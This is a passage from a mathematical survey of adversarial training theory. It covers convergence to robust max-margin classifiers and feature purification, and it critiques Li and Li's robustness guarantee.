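Ordinary regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, which stops the weights from growing forever. Adversarial training of a linear classifier instead subtracts the penalty from the score. Doubling $w$ doubles both the score and the penalty, so if every example has a positive worst-case score, larger weights always lower the loss. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved that the loss has no minimum at finite weights as long as some linear classifier withstands perturbations larger than $c$ on the whole training set. (This is a different Li from the one behind the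 feature-averaging theorem.) If $c$ is larger than the perturbations any linear classifier can withstand on the whole training set, the best weights are finite, and adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with an explicit regularisation penalty.

### Where adversarial training ends up

Below the threshold the weights grow without limit, so only their direction matters. Late in ordinary training, the examples with the lowest scores determine this direction. In adversarial training, the examples with the lowest worst-case scores do. Li, Fang and colleagues proved that the weights converge to the robust max-margin direction,

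$$u(c)=\arg\max_{\|w\|_2=1}\ \min_i\ \big(y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-c\|w\|_1\big).$$

Their proof for the max norm requires a step size that shrinks exponentially with $\sqrt d$. For a small colour image with $d=3072$, the step size would be around $10^{-24}$ if the hidden constant is 1. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) proves the same limit for any constant step size.

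With Euclidean perturbations, the penalty is $c\|w\|_2$, which equals $c$ for every vector of length 1. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change which direction is best, so adversarial training and gradient descent have the same limit. This fits the result in Section 1 that gradient descent already makes a linear classifier as robust as possible in Euclidean distance. Adversarial training can improve the final linear classifier only when the attacker's perturbations are measured in a different norm.

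Feng and Paudice give a small example for the max norm with two training points, $x_1=(\tfrac12,\tfrac14)$ and $x_2=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, both labeled $+1$, and a training radius of $c=\tfrac14$. Ordinary training tends to the direction $(2,1)$, the direction of $x_1$, which is the point nearer the boundary.

In adversarial training, the attacker subtracts $\tfrac14$ from every coordinate that has a positive weight. This turns $x_1$ into $(\tfrac14,0)$ and $x_2$ into $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$. Since the attacker can reduce the second coordinate of $x_1$ to zero, putting positive weight on it doesn't raise the worst-case score of $x_1$. A negative second weight would only lower the score of $x_2$. The best direction is therefore $(1,0)$, which puts all the weight on the first coordinate.

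A direction $w$ tolerates a change of up to $\min_i\langle w,x_i\rangle/\|w\|_1$ in every coordinate. For $(2,1)$ the weaker point is $x_1$, with $(1+\tfrac14)/3=\tfrac5{12}$.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, $c=1/4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting direction | $(2,1)$ | $(1,0)$ |
| Largest tolerated change per coordinate | $5/12\approx0.417$ | $1/2$ |
| Euclidean distance from the nearest point to the boundary | $\sqrt5/4\approx0.559$ | $1/2$ |

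Adversarial training raises the tolerance by 20%, to the highest value any linear classifier without a bias can reach on these points, but reduces the Euclidean margin by about 11%.

The improvement can be much larger in high dimensions. On a single example $x=(2,\tfrac1q,\dots,\tfrac1q)$ with $q^2$ small coordinates, ordinary training tends to the direction of $x$, which tolerates a change of only $5/(q+2)$ per coordinate. Adversarial training with $c$ between $1/q$ and 2 drops all the small coordinates and tolerates a change of 2. For $q=100$ the tolerance rises from 0.049 to 2, a factor of about 40, which grows without bound as $q$ increases. The ordinary classifier is fragile for the same reason as the digit classifier in Section 1.

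In the limit of infinite training, adversarial training provably beats gradient descent on some linear problems by an arbitrarily large factor. If the training radius is below the threshold, the limiting classifier withstands perturbations of that size on every training example. But whoever trains the model has to choose the radius without knowing the threshold. Adversarial examples also aren't necessary here, since coordinate descent (Section 1) reaches the most robust classifier without them.

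### Why gradient descent is slow to reach the best margin

Even when gradient descent converges to the best possible limit, it may do so only at a rate of $1/\ln t$, as in the two-neuron example of Smorodinsky and colleagues from Section 3. The logarithm comes from how the weights grow. The network is $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x+b_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x+b_2)$. Eventually, the first neuron is active only at the positive point, $1$, and the second only at the negative point, $-1$.

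Let $u=w_1+b_1$ be the score of the positive point. The loss is exponential, so each step adds $\tfrac\eta2e^{-u}$ to both $w_1$ and $b_1$. Therefore

$$u_{t+1}=u_t+\eta e^{-u_t},\qquad e^{u_{t+1}}\approx e^{u_t}+\eta,\qquad u_t\approx\ln(\eta t).$$

The higher the score, the smaller the next step, so the score grows only logarithmically. The second neuron's score grows in the same way.

Slow growth would not matter if the boundary were in the right place from the start of this phase. But since each step changes $w_1$ and $b_1$ by the same amount, their difference $w_1-b_1$ never changes, and neither does $w_2+b_2$. Solving for the boundary gives

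$$x^\star\approx\frac{(w_1-b_1)+(w_2+b_2)}{2\ln(\eta t)}.$$

The numerator is an imbalance in the starting weights that training can't remove. If the biases start at zero, as is common, the boundary starts at exactly 0, the best position. Early training then pushes it away, and it returns at the logarithmic rate.

Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow. In about 10% of their successful runs from standard starting weights, the boundary's distance from 0 is asymptotically at least $1/\ln(\eta t)$. Getting within 0.01 of the best position would take around $e^{100}/\eta$ steps, which is impossible. Getting within 0.1 takes about $e^{10}/\eta$ steps, or 440,000 at their step size of 0.05, and at that distance the margin is 90% of the best possible. The slow rate therefore matters mainly to someone who needs the last few percent of the margin, or whose starting weights are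 badly unbalanced.

### Reaching a given margin sooner

In *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) asked how many steps it takes to reach a fixed margin $\alpha$ smaller than the best possible margin $\gamma$. They used linear classifiers, Euclidean perturbations and inputs of length at most 1.

Their argument is easiest to follow for the perceptron, an old algorithm that changes its weights only when it gets an example wrong. The adversarial version also changes them when a perturbation of length $\alpha$ could make it get the example wrong. Each update adds $yx-\alpha w/\|w\|$ to the weights. Let $w^*$ be the max-margin direction, with length 1. Every update raises $\langle w,w^*\rangle$ by at least $\gamma-\alpha$ and raises $\|w\|^2$ by at most $(1+\alpha)^2$. After $T$ updates from zero,

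$$T(\gamma-\alpha)\le\langle w,w^*\rangle\le\|w\|\le\sqrt T\,(1+\alpha),\qquad\text{so}\qquad T\le\Big(\frac{1+\alpha}{\gamma-\alpha}\Big)^2.$$

Once the updates stop, every training example has a margin of at least $\alpha$. If the best margin is 1, the algorithm reaches a margin of 0.9 after at most 361 updates, regardless of the dimension.

For logistic regression on $n$ examples, Charles and colleagues prove that adversarial training needs slightly more than order $n/(\eta(\gamma-\alpha)^2)$ steps. Adversarial training is fast because an example with a margin below $\alpha$ has a negative worst-case score, so it contributes to the gradient with at least half of the maximum strength. In ordinary training, this contribution fades as soon as the classifier gets the unperturbed example right.

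They contrast this with gradient descent on a single positive example, $x=(1,0)$, starting from the weights $(0,s)$. Gradient descent never changes the second weight, so it has to make the first one large enough to dominate. Since the first weight grows like $\ln t$, reaching margin $\alpha$ takes about

$$\exp\Big(\frac{\alpha s}{\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}}\Big)$$

steps. Charles and colleagues state a larger lower bound, $\exp(s/(1-\alpha))$, which appears to be a mistake. For $s=1$ and $\alpha=0.9$ it would mean at least 22,000 steps, but working through the updates by hand gives a margin above 0.9 after nine. Their conclusion survives, because the correct number is still exponential in $s$.

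For $s=10$, $\alpha=0.9$ and a step size of 1, gradient descent needs about 900 million steps, while adversarial training needs 13 because its penalty also shrinks the second weight. However, gradient descent from zero weights reaches the best margin in this example after one step, so the gap comes from a bad starting point, much like the leftover weights in Section 3.

Guaranteeing this speed takes gradient steps as well as adversarial examples, because the gradient steps keep the weights moving towards a large margin. Charles and colleagues also considered a version that keeps every adversarial example it generates and, in each round, switches to some linear classifier that classifies them all correctly. In the worst case, this version can keep choosing classifiers with a small margin for a number of rounds exponential in the dimension. Each new adversarial example rules out only a small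 range of directions, and a high-dimensional space has exponentially many directions far from one another.

In experiments on artificial data and on measurements of iris flowers, adversarial training quickly reached a margin equal to its training radius, then progressed more slowly. A larger radius therefore generally gives a larger margin at any given step, but the bound on the number of steps grows as the radius approaches $\gamma$. Li, Fang and colleagues balance these effects by choosing the radius based on the planned number of steps $T$. The distance from the max-margin direction then falls like $1/\sqrt T$ (ignoring logarithms), compared with $1/\log T$ for gradient descent.

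### Larger steps without adversarial examples

Gradient descent is slow because its steps shrink with the loss, so a more direct remedy is to make the steps larger. Normalised gradient descent, the faster optimiser from Section 3, does this by dividing each step by the training loss. The weights then grow in proportion to the number of steps rather than to its logarithm.

*Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compares such methods with and without adversarial examples. *Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast via Progressive Norm Rescaling* (2023) repeatedly rescales the weights, so that they don't have to grow through gradient steps alone. The table gives the best known bounds, ignoring constants, on how far a linear classifier's margin is from the maximum after $T$ steps on $n$ examples. The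 adversarial rows are for Euclidean perturbations.

| Method | Shortfall in the margin |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, constant steps | $\log n/\log T$ |
| Normalised gradient descent | $\log n/T$ |
| The same with momentum | $\log n/T^2$ |
| Progressive norm rescaling | $e^{-T}$ |
| Adversarial training with normalised steps | $\log n/T$ |
| The same with acceleration | $\log n/T^2$ |

Momentum and acceleration both use earlier steps to choose the next one. Wang and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the adversarial rates matched those on clean data, since earlier work had suggested adversarial training might be slower. The match also means adversarial examples do not improve the rate once the steps are normalised. Under Euclidean perturbations, adversarial training of a linear classifier therefore has no proven advantage over ordinary training with a better choice of step size, in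 either the final solution or the speed.

These fast rates are for linear classifiers. Smorodinsky and colleagues point out that it isn't clear whether the accelerated methods keep gradient descent's implicit bias in a neural network.

### Slow convergence in the max norm

The max norm is where adversarial training can reach a better linear classifier, but the results on speed are much less favourable there. Feng and Paudice prove that the distance to the robust max-margin direction shrinks at a rate of

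$$\frac{\ln\ln t}{\ln t},$$

slightly slower than the $1/\ln t$ of ordinary gradient descent. They also prove that training on their two-point example converges at exactly this rate.

A rough calculation shows why. The attacker turns the points into $(\tfrac14,0)$ and $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$. The first weight grows like $4\ln t$, by the same mechanism as before. Only $x_2$ pulls on the second weight, and this pull weakens as the second weight grows:

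$$\frac{dw_2}{dt}\approx\frac4t\,e^{-w_2/4},\qquad\text{so}\qquad w_2\approx4\ln\ln t.$$

The ratio of the second weight to the first should be zero, but it falls only like $\ln\ln t/\ln t$. After a million steps it is still about 0.19, and the classifier tolerates a change of about 0.46 per coordinate, against 0.5 in the limit. But starting from zero weights, the classifier tolerates more than the training radius of 0.25 after the first step. Training can therefore approach the best direction slowly and still quickly reach a given level of robustness, which is what Charles and colleagues measured.

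Feng and Paudice's second negative result is harder to reconcile with fast convergence. For any radius $c$ between 0 and 2 and any number of steps $T>64/c$, they construct a dataset on which the adversarial loss after $T$ steps is still above a positive constant that depends only on $c$. This holds for every constant step size, even though the lowest possible loss is zero. If training continues forever, the loss goes up infinitely many times.

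The dataset is the single example $(2,\tfrac1q,\dots,\tfrac1q)$ from above, with $q=4T^2$. The small coordinates are all below $c$, so their weights should be zero. But the penalty pushes each of these weights towards zero by about $c$ times the step size, which overshoots, so the weights jump back and forth across zero. Each jump lowers the worst-case score only slightly, but there are $16T^4$ of them at every step. With large steps, their combined effect lowers the score by at least $\eta cT^2/2$ by the end of the budget, while the large coordinate raises it by at most $4\eta T$. With very small steps, the weights barely move and the loss stays near its starting value. Adversarial training therefore takes a long time to gain anything on the same data where it eventually gains the most.

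This result doesn't contradict the bound of Charles and colleagues, which doesn't depend on the dimension, because their theorem doesn't cover this attacker. The theorem requires the Euclidean radius to be smaller than the best margin, which can't exceed the length of the example. Here the example has a length of only 2.2, while a change of $c$ in every coordinate has a Euclidean length of about $cq$, which is 40,000 for $c=1$ and $T=100$.

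A lemma from Zou, Frei and Gu (2021), in *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*, covers both norms and shows how the dimension comes in. Choose any comparison weights $w^*$. With inputs of size at most 1 in the relevant norm, adversarial training from zero comes within $\varepsilon$ of the adversarial loss of $w^*$, at some point in the first $K$ steps, where

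$$K=\frac{16\|w^*\|_2^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ (Euclidean)},\qquad K=\frac{16\,d\,\|w^*\|_2^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ (max norm)}.$$

For the max norm, the step size must be of order $\varepsilon/d$. Feng and Paudice's construction has $d \approx 16T^4$, so the budget $T$ is only about $d^{1/4}/2$ steps, far fewer than the order of $d$ steps that the lemma allows.

| | Charles and colleagues | Feng and Paudice | Zou and colleagues (lemma) |
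|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | Euclidean | Max norm | Both |
| Radius | Below the Euclidean margin | Below the max-norm threshold | At most about the size of the inputs |
| Step size | Below a limit set by $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ | Any constant | Of order $\varepsilon$ or $\varepsilon/d$ |
| Role of the dimension | None | Grows with the time budget | Steps grow in proportion to $d$ in the max norm |

The negative result therefore rules out a single bound on the number of steps for all dimensions, but it doesn't rule out polynomial time. The construction is also extreme, since its datasets have at least about 19 million coordinates even when $c$ is close to 2. For linear classifiers with separable data, adversarial training passes all three tests from Section 1, although the number of steps can depend heavily on the dimension. Convergence proofs for very wide networks (Section 7) need further assumptions.

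### Labels with errors

The margin results above concern the training examples and assume that a linear classifier can get all of them right. Zou and colleagues instead allow any pattern of wrong labels and bound the robust error on new inputs. They compare adversarial training with the best halfspace (a linear classifier without a bias). Let $\mathrm{OPT}$ be the lowest robust error of any halfspace at the given radius.

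If the best halfspace keeps a clear distance $\gamma_0$ from every input, including those it gets wrong, and the radius is $(1-\nu)\gamma_0$, then adversarial training reaches a robust error of order $\mathrm{OPT}/(\nu\gamma_0)$, ignoring logarithms. When inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, as with Gaussian data, the guarantee is weaker. It is of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{OPT}}$ for Euclidean perturbations and

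$$d^{1/4}\sqrt{\mathrm{OPT}}+d^{1/2}\,\mathrm{OPT}$$

for the max norm. If the best halfspace has a robust error of 1%, these bounds are 10% for Euclidean perturbations and 81% for the max norm in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, with the hidden factors set to 1. The second figure is worse than guessing on unperturbed inputs, so the max-norm bound is informative only when the dimension or the best achievable error is much smaller.

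Part of the problem is the logistic loss, which keeps growing as an example's score gets worse, so a few mislabelled examples can have a large influence. Zou and colleagues also analyse a loss that levels off for badly misclassified examples, which improves the bounds to order $\mathrm{OPT}$ for Euclidean perturbations and $d^{1/4}\,\mathrm{OPT}$ for the max norm. However, the max-norm bound requires the radius $r$ to be at most of order $d^{-3/4}$ and the best halfspace's error on unperturbed inputs to be at most of order $r/d$. In 784 dimensions, with constants of 1, this allows only about one error in 100,000.

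These theorems show that adversarial training tolerates label errors, but not that it does better than gradient descent, because they don't include a matching limit on gradient descent. For random label flips, *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (2020) proves that robust halfspaces are learnable in polynomial time. According to Zou and colleagues, that paper's method is ordinary gradient descent on unperturbed examples, with a loss that penalizes small margins.

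## Does adversarial training provably make neural networks learn robust features?

In a linear classifier, adversarial training can change only the direction of one weight vector. In a neural network, the perturbation also affects which neurons are active, so training on perturbed inputs can change what each neuron responds to. Two papers claim to prove that adversarial training makes a network more robust than gradient descent does. They use different kinds of artificial data, and neither covers the multi-cluster data on which gradient descent averages features.

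### Small mixtures hidden in the weights

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, studied inputs that are sums of a few patterns from a large dictionary. If the patterns are $M_1,M_2,\dots$, an input and its label are

$$x=\sum_j z_jM_j+\xi,\qquad y=\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_j w^*_jz_j\Big),$$

where $\xi$ is noise and most of the coefficients $z_j$ are zero. This is a sparse coding model. Every pattern in the dictionary has some bearing on the label, but any one input contains only a few patterns.

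They attribute fragility to ordinary training, which leaves a "dense mixture" in each neuron's weights, meaning a small amount of a great many patterns. The mixture has little effect on a normal input, which contains few patterns, but an attacker can add a little of every pattern at once.

A simplified example shows how much damage a small mixture can do. Suppose there are a million perpendicular patterns of length 1, each input contains 100 of them with coefficients $z_j=\pm0.1$, and every $w^*_j$ is $\pm1$. The label depends on the sum $s=\sum_j w^*_jz_j$, which is typically about 1 in size. Each pattern $M_j$ has one neuron, with weight vector $w^*_jM_j$. The neuron takes the inner product of this vector with the input and moves it 0.05 towards zero, or outputs zero if its absolute value is below 0.05. The outputs of the 100 active neurons add up to a score of $s/2$.

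A perturbation shorter than 0.05 cannot switch any neuron on or off. The active weight vectors are perpendicular, so the score changes by at most $\sqrt{100}=10$ per unit of distance. An input with $s=1$ therefore withstands perturbations of length up to about 0.05.

Adding a mixture of length 0.3 in the direction $u=\frac1{1000}\sum_jw^*_jM_j$ to every weight vector leaves each neuron with a cosine of 0.96 with its own pattern and changes the score on a normal input by only $0.03s$. But all 100 active neurons now contain the same mixture, so moving the input along $u$ changes the score by about $100\times0.3=30$ per unit of distance. The critical radius therefore falls from 0.05 to about 0.017. With $k$ active neurons, the shared part of their weights contributes to the score's rate of change in proportion to $k$, while the perpendicular parts contribute only $\sqrt k$.

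Gradient descent produces such mixtures because each step adds a multiple of $yx$ to the weights of the active neurons. The label is slightly correlated with every pattern, so over many examples these steps add a little of every pattern to each neuron, roughly in the direction $u$. Like $S$ in the cluster model, $u$ combines all the features with the signs of their labels. In the cluster model this combination makes up nearly all of each neuron's weights, but here it is a small addition to a neuron that has otherwise specialised.

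### How training on perturbed inputs removes the mixtures

Let $G$ be the gradient of the network's score with respect to the input. An attack of length $r$ that follows the gradient adds $-y\,rG/\|G\|$ to the input. When gradient descent trains on the perturbed input, the step for an active neuron is therefore proportional to

$$y\Big(x-y\,r\frac{G}{\|G\|}\Big)=yx-r\frac{G}{\|G\|}.$$

The second term subtracts the direction of the attack from the weights. In the example, $G$ points almost entirely along $u$ because of the mixtures. With $r=0.01$, each perturbed input subtracts about 0.0095 along $u$, while the data add only about 0.0008 on average, so the mixture shrinks until it disappears. Along the neuron's own pattern, the data add about 0.008 and the attack subtracts only 0.0003, so the pattern keeps growing. Allen-Zhu and Li call this process feature purification.

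These figures assume that every example has equal influence on training and that the neurons have already specialised. Allen-Zhu and Li prove their result for a two-layer ReLU network that starts from random weights. After ordinary training, the network is accurate on new data but not robust at a certain small radius. Adversarial training from that point produces a network that resists every perturbation of the same radius, even if the training attack is only the fast gradient method (FGM), which takes a single step along the gradient. A second version of the theorem covers perturbations in the max norm.

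They also prove that some simpler models cannot be robust at this radius, whatever algorithm trains them. These include linear classifiers, low-degree polynomials and the neural tangent kernel of the same network, a linearised model in which the neurons barely move from their starting directions. So the improvement depends on what the neurons learn, and no one could have predicted it from a theory of linear classifiers.

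This is a separation result in the sense of Section 1. Both kinds of training use the same examples and the same network, and both need only polynomially many steps, so Allen-Zhu and Li's result passes all three tests for one family of distributions. How far it applies to images depends on how well sparse coding describes them. The theorem also assumes that adversarial training starts from a network that has already learned to recognise the patterns through ordinary training, whereas in practice it often starts from random weights.

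On CIFAR-10, they looked for signs of purification by comparing each neuron's weights at different stages of training. If adversarial training mostly cleans up existing features, a neuron's weights before and after it should have a high cosine similarity (say, 0.8), while both should have a low cosine similarity to the random initial weights (say, 0.2). They report that most neurons fit this pattern. This is good evidence that adversarial training modifies existing features instead of learning new ones from scratch. It is weaker evidence that the change consists of removing a small dense mixture, because at a cosine similarity of 0.8, the part of the new weights perpendicular to the old ones is still 60% as long as the full new weight vector.

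### Strong features that are rare, weak features that are common

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, describe a larger change, in which adversarial training makes the network rely on different features altogether. They wanted a non-linear model because ordinary training on simple Gaussian data already gives a linear classifier the largest Euclidean margin, so that classifier doesn't reproduce the fragility of real networks.

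An input in their model consists of $P$ patches, each a vector with $d$ coordinates. Every class $j$ has a robust feature $u_j$ and a non-robust feature $v_j$. An input of class $y$ has $N_R$ patches of the first kind below and $N_N$ of the second:

$$x_p=\alpha u_y+\xi_p\qquad\text{or}\qquad x_p=\beta v_y+\xi_p.$$

The noise $\xi_p$ is about as long as the weak feature $\beta v_y$. In a picture of a cat, the ears might be a strong feature that appears in a few patches, and the texture of the fur a weak one that appears in many. Each feature lies along its own coordinate axis, and an attacker may change every coordinate by at most $\epsilon$. The strengths vary a little at random in the paper, but the important conditions are

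$$\alpha>\epsilon>\beta\qquad\text{and}\qquad N_N\beta^3>N_R\alpha^3,$$

with $\alpha$ much larger than $\epsilon$ and a wide gap in the second inequality too. An attacker can therefore erase a weak feature and put another class's weak feature in its place, but can't erase a strong one. The second condition is demanding. If the strong feature is ten times as strong as the weak one, each strong patch needs more than a thousand weak patches to outweigh it.

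The network is a small convolutional one that adds up each filter's results over all the patches:

$$F_i(X)=\sum_{r=1}^m\sum_{p=1}^P g(\langle w_{i,r},x_p\rangle),\qquad g(z)=\begin{cases}0&z\le0\\ z^3/(3\varrho^2)&0\le z\le\varrho\\ z-\tfrac23\varrho&z\ge\varrho.\end{cases}$$

Each class has $m$ filters $w_{i,r}$, and the outputs $F_i$ go through a softmax. The function $g$ is a ReLU with a smooth start, and $\varrho$ sets where the smooth part ends. The filters have no biases.

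According to the theorem, a network trained in the ordinary way from random weights classifies all the training data and nearly all new inputs correctly after polynomially many steps, but it relies on the weak features. Replacing the weak feature in each patch with the weak feature of another class chosen at random makes the network misclassify the input almost every time. This attack, like the one on clusters in Section 2, doesn't depend on the trained network.

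In the adversarial version, each training step first perturbs the inputs with one gradient step that lowers the correct class's output. The theorem guarantees that after polynomially many steps the network relies on the strong features and is robust to every perturbation up to $\epsilon$, on the training data and on nearly all new inputs.

### How the attack stops the weak feature from growing

Early in training, a filter for class $i$ is roughly $Au_i+Bv_i$ plus what remains of its random starting weights. The amounts $A$ and $B$ start out small, in the cubic part of $g$, where ordinary gradient descent makes them grow at rates proportional to

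$$N_R\alpha^3A^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad N_N\beta^3B^2.$$

The squares make a small advantage grow quickly. Li and Li ran a simulation with one strong patch of strength 2 and fifteen weak patches of strength 1, so the two factors are $8$ and $15$. By these equations, if $A$ and $B$ start out equal, $A$ has only about doubled by the time $B$ becomes very large. The network then classifies the training examples confidently, the gradients shrink, and $A$ never catches up.

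During adversarial training, the attack weakens each feature before the network learns from it. In a patch with the weak feature, a single gradient step of size $\tilde\eta$ changes the strength from $\beta$ to

$$\beta-\min\Big\{\epsilon,\ \tilde\eta\sum_r g'(\beta B_r)\,B_r\Big\},$$

where $B_r$ is the amount of the weak feature in filter $r$. At first the $B_r$ are tiny, so the attack hardly changes anything and training proceeds as usual, with the weak feature growing faster. The attack strengthens as the filters learn the feature. Since $\epsilon>\beta$, it can eventually erase the weak feature from the training patches completely, and the filters then have nothing left to learn from.

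In the simulation, $\tilde\eta=1000$ and $\varrho=1$. If one filter dominates, the attack erases the weak feature once $B$ reaches about 0.1. The fifteen weak patches together then add only $15\times0.1^3/3=0.005$ to the correct class's output. This is enough to rank the correct class first on an unperturbed input, but it hardly lowers the loss, so the gradients that drive the strong feature stay large. In ordinary training, the weak feature keeps growing until it has lowered the loss so much that little gradient remains.

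With $\epsilon=1.2$, the attack also weakens the strong feature, but only from 2 to 0.8. The growth rate depends on the cube of the strength, so this cuts the feature's growth to about a sixteenth but doesn't stop it. The simulation had these two phases. For about the first 150 epochs, the network learned mainly the weak features and had perfect clean accuracy but no robust accuracy. Then the strong features and robust accuracy began to rise.

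This explains quite clearly how training on perturbed inputs can switch which of two features the network relies on more. The proof is less complete for adversarial training than for ordinary training, because many of its lemmas are supported only by a remark that the argument is similar to the ordinary case.

### A gap in the robustness guarantee

The final claim, that the network resists every perturbation up to $\epsilon$, appears to be wrong under the paper's assumptions. The attack used in training only lowers the output of the correct class, but an attacker can also raise the output of a wrong class $j$ by adding its strong feature, $\epsilon u_j$, to every patch.

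Li and Li's own example of a robust network has one filter per class, $w_i=\gamma u_i$ for some large $\gamma$. After this attack, and ignoring noise, class $j$ has an output of $P\,g(\gamma\epsilon)$, while the correct class has at most $N_R\,g(\gamma\alpha)$. Since $P\ge N_N$, $\epsilon>\beta$ and $g$ never grows faster than a cube,

$$P\,g(\gamma\epsilon)>N_N\,g(\gamma\beta)\ \ge\ N_N\Big(\frac\beta\alpha\Big)^3g(\gamma\alpha)\ >\ N_R\,g(\gamma\alpha),$$

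and the wrong class wins. The last step is the condition $N_N\beta^3>N_R\alpha^3$. The assumption that makes ordinary training prefer the weak feature therefore also guarantees that this attack works. With the simulation's numbers, the wrong class gets about $16\times1.2\gamma=19\gamma$ and the correct class at most $2\gamma$.

In the proof for this example, Li and Li treat the number of patches as a fixed constant, which conflicts with their other conditions when $\alpha$ is much larger than $\beta$. Their final bound for the trained network also leaves out what an attacker adds along the wrong class's strong feature. The same attack should therefore succeed after adversarial training if the filters have learned the strong features of different classes about equally well.

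The random starting weights are another problem, as in Section 3. In Li and Li's description, the trained filters still contain these weights in full. The weights' absolute values add up to about $0.8\sqrt d$ per filter, so changing every coordinate of a patch by $\epsilon$ can raise a wrong class's inner product by about $0.8\,\epsilon\sqrt d$, while the correct class's output grows only like $\log d$.

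The simulation doesn't settle the question, because its perturbation radius is too large. Two inputs from different classes with the same noise differ by at most 2 in any coordinate. By the halfway argument in Section 2, no classifier can have a robust accuracy above one half at $\epsilon=1.2$ when the two classes are equally common. Li and Li measured robust accuracy with PGD, which could easily fail to find the attack above, since $g$ is almost flat near zero and the gradient is therefore tiny in the direction of a feature that is absent from the input.

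If the analysis of $A$ and $B$ is right, adversarial training protects the network against the swap of weak features that fools an ordinarily trained one, but this is a weaker result than robustness to all perturbations. Giving each filter a negative bias of about half the strong feature's strength would also stop the attack through the strong features, as long as $\epsilon<\alpha/2$. The biases in the robust ReLU network of Section 2 serve the same purpose. But such biases can't simply be added to the theorem, because they would change how the filters grow during training.

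| | Allen-Zhu and Li | Li and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sums of a few patterns from a dictionary | Patches with strong rare features and weak common ones |
| Why ordinary training is fragile | Small mixtures of many patterns in each neuron | Filters learn the weak features |
| What adversarial training changes | It removes the mixtures | It stops the weak features and lets the strong ones grow |
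| Starting weights for adversarial training | Already trained on clean data | Random |
| Claimed guarantee | Every perturbation of the stated radius | Every perturbation of the stated radius |
| Main weakness | Depends on the sparse coding model | The guarantee appears to fail for attacks that add strong features |

Li and Li's result would pass the three tests if the guarantee held, since they use the same examples and network in both cases and a polynomial number of steps. They give a plausible account of how adversarial training changes the features, but they have not established a separation against all perturbations. They leave deeper networks and multi-step attacks such as PGD to future work.

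### Robust and non-robust features in real images

Li and Li also tested their account on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. To measure which features a network had learned, they rebuilt each image from its internal representation in a reference network, much as Ilyas and colleagues did (Section 3). The rebuilt images had mostly non-robust features if the reference network was trained ordinarily, and mostly robust features if it was trained adversarially. A network's accuracy on each set indicates how well it can use those features alone.

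The networks were a ResNet18 for MNIST and a larger WideResNet for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two datasets. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on non-robust features | Accuracy on robust features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.6 | 0.0 | 88.1 | 44.6 |
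| MNIST | Adversarial | 99.4 | 94.4 | 39.5 | 69.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.7 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 61.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 86.3 | 45.1 | 10.9 | 67.9 |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 96.8 | 0.2 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 92.0 | 58.6 | 35.5 | 77.0 |

On all three datasets, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the non-robust features and raised it on the robust ones, as the theory predicts. The sizes of the changes fit the theory less well. In the theory, ordinary training learns almost nothing of the robust features, but the ordinarily trained networks here classified between 45% and 65% of examples correctly using those features, compared with roughly 10% for guessing. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised this accuracy by less than seven points, while accuracy on the non-robust features fell almost to chance, so most of the change there was the loss of non-robust features.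 Even then, robust accuracy reached only 45%, so using robust features isn't enough to make a network robust.

The measurement is also somewhat circular, because the reference networks define which features count as robust. An adversarially trained network may do well on images built with another adversarially trained network only because the two networks are alike.

In a separate CIFAR-10 test, Li and Li perturbed an image so that a reference network's internal representation of it moved towards that of an image from another class, then tried the perturbed image on a different network. Against an ordinarily trained network, perturbations turned dogs into cats 80% of the time when the reference was ordinarily trained and 10% when it was adversarially trained. For cars into planes, the figures were 54% and 1%. Against an adversarially trained network, both kinds of perturbation mostly failed,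 but those made with an adversarially trained reference worked better, turning dogs into cats 26% of the time, compared with 15%. This supports the idea that the two kinds of training lead networks to depend on different features. Because the test measures changes in predictions under attack, it doesn't require a network to interpret rebuilt images.

### Does adversarial training escape feature averaging?

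Neither theorem covers the multi-cluster data of Section 2, where each class has several equally strong and equally common features. In the sparse coding model, a neuron already has a dominant pattern before adversarial training, so removing the mixture leaves something useful. On cluster data, ordinary training leaves a neuron with little besides the mixture. Li and Li's model has only one robust feature per class, so a neuron cannot average several robust features of the same class.

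Adversarial training does change which networks count as good solutions. When the training radius $r$ is above $\sqrt{d/k}$, the critical radius of the averaging network, the attack along $S$ reverses its answer at a cluster centre. If $C$ is the overall scale of the network, the worst-case loss there is at least

$$\log\Big(1+e^{C(r\sqrt{kd}-d)}\Big)>\log2\approx0.69.$$

Larger weights only increase the averaging network's loss under attack. For ten clusters in 3072 dimensions and $r=20$, the attack lowers this network's score from 3072 to $-433$. The worst attack of the same length on the decoupled network with biases lowers its score from 1536 to 427. After multiplying both networks' outputs by 0.01, the worst-case loss is 4.3 for the averaging network and 0.014 for the decoupled network. Because the decoupled network's score stays positive, scaling it up brings its loss as close to zero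 as desired, so the averaging network can't minimise the adversarial training objective at this radius.

However, this doesn't prove that training finds the decoupled network, because other networks can also have a low adversarial loss. A neuron that responds to two clusters, with weight vector $\mu_1+\mu_2$ and a bias of $-d/2$, keeps its state under perturbations up to $\sqrt{d/8}=19.6$. With ten clusters, a training radius of 18 is above the critical radius of 17.5, so it rules out full averaging, but it is below 19.6, so it still allows neurons that average pairs of clusters.

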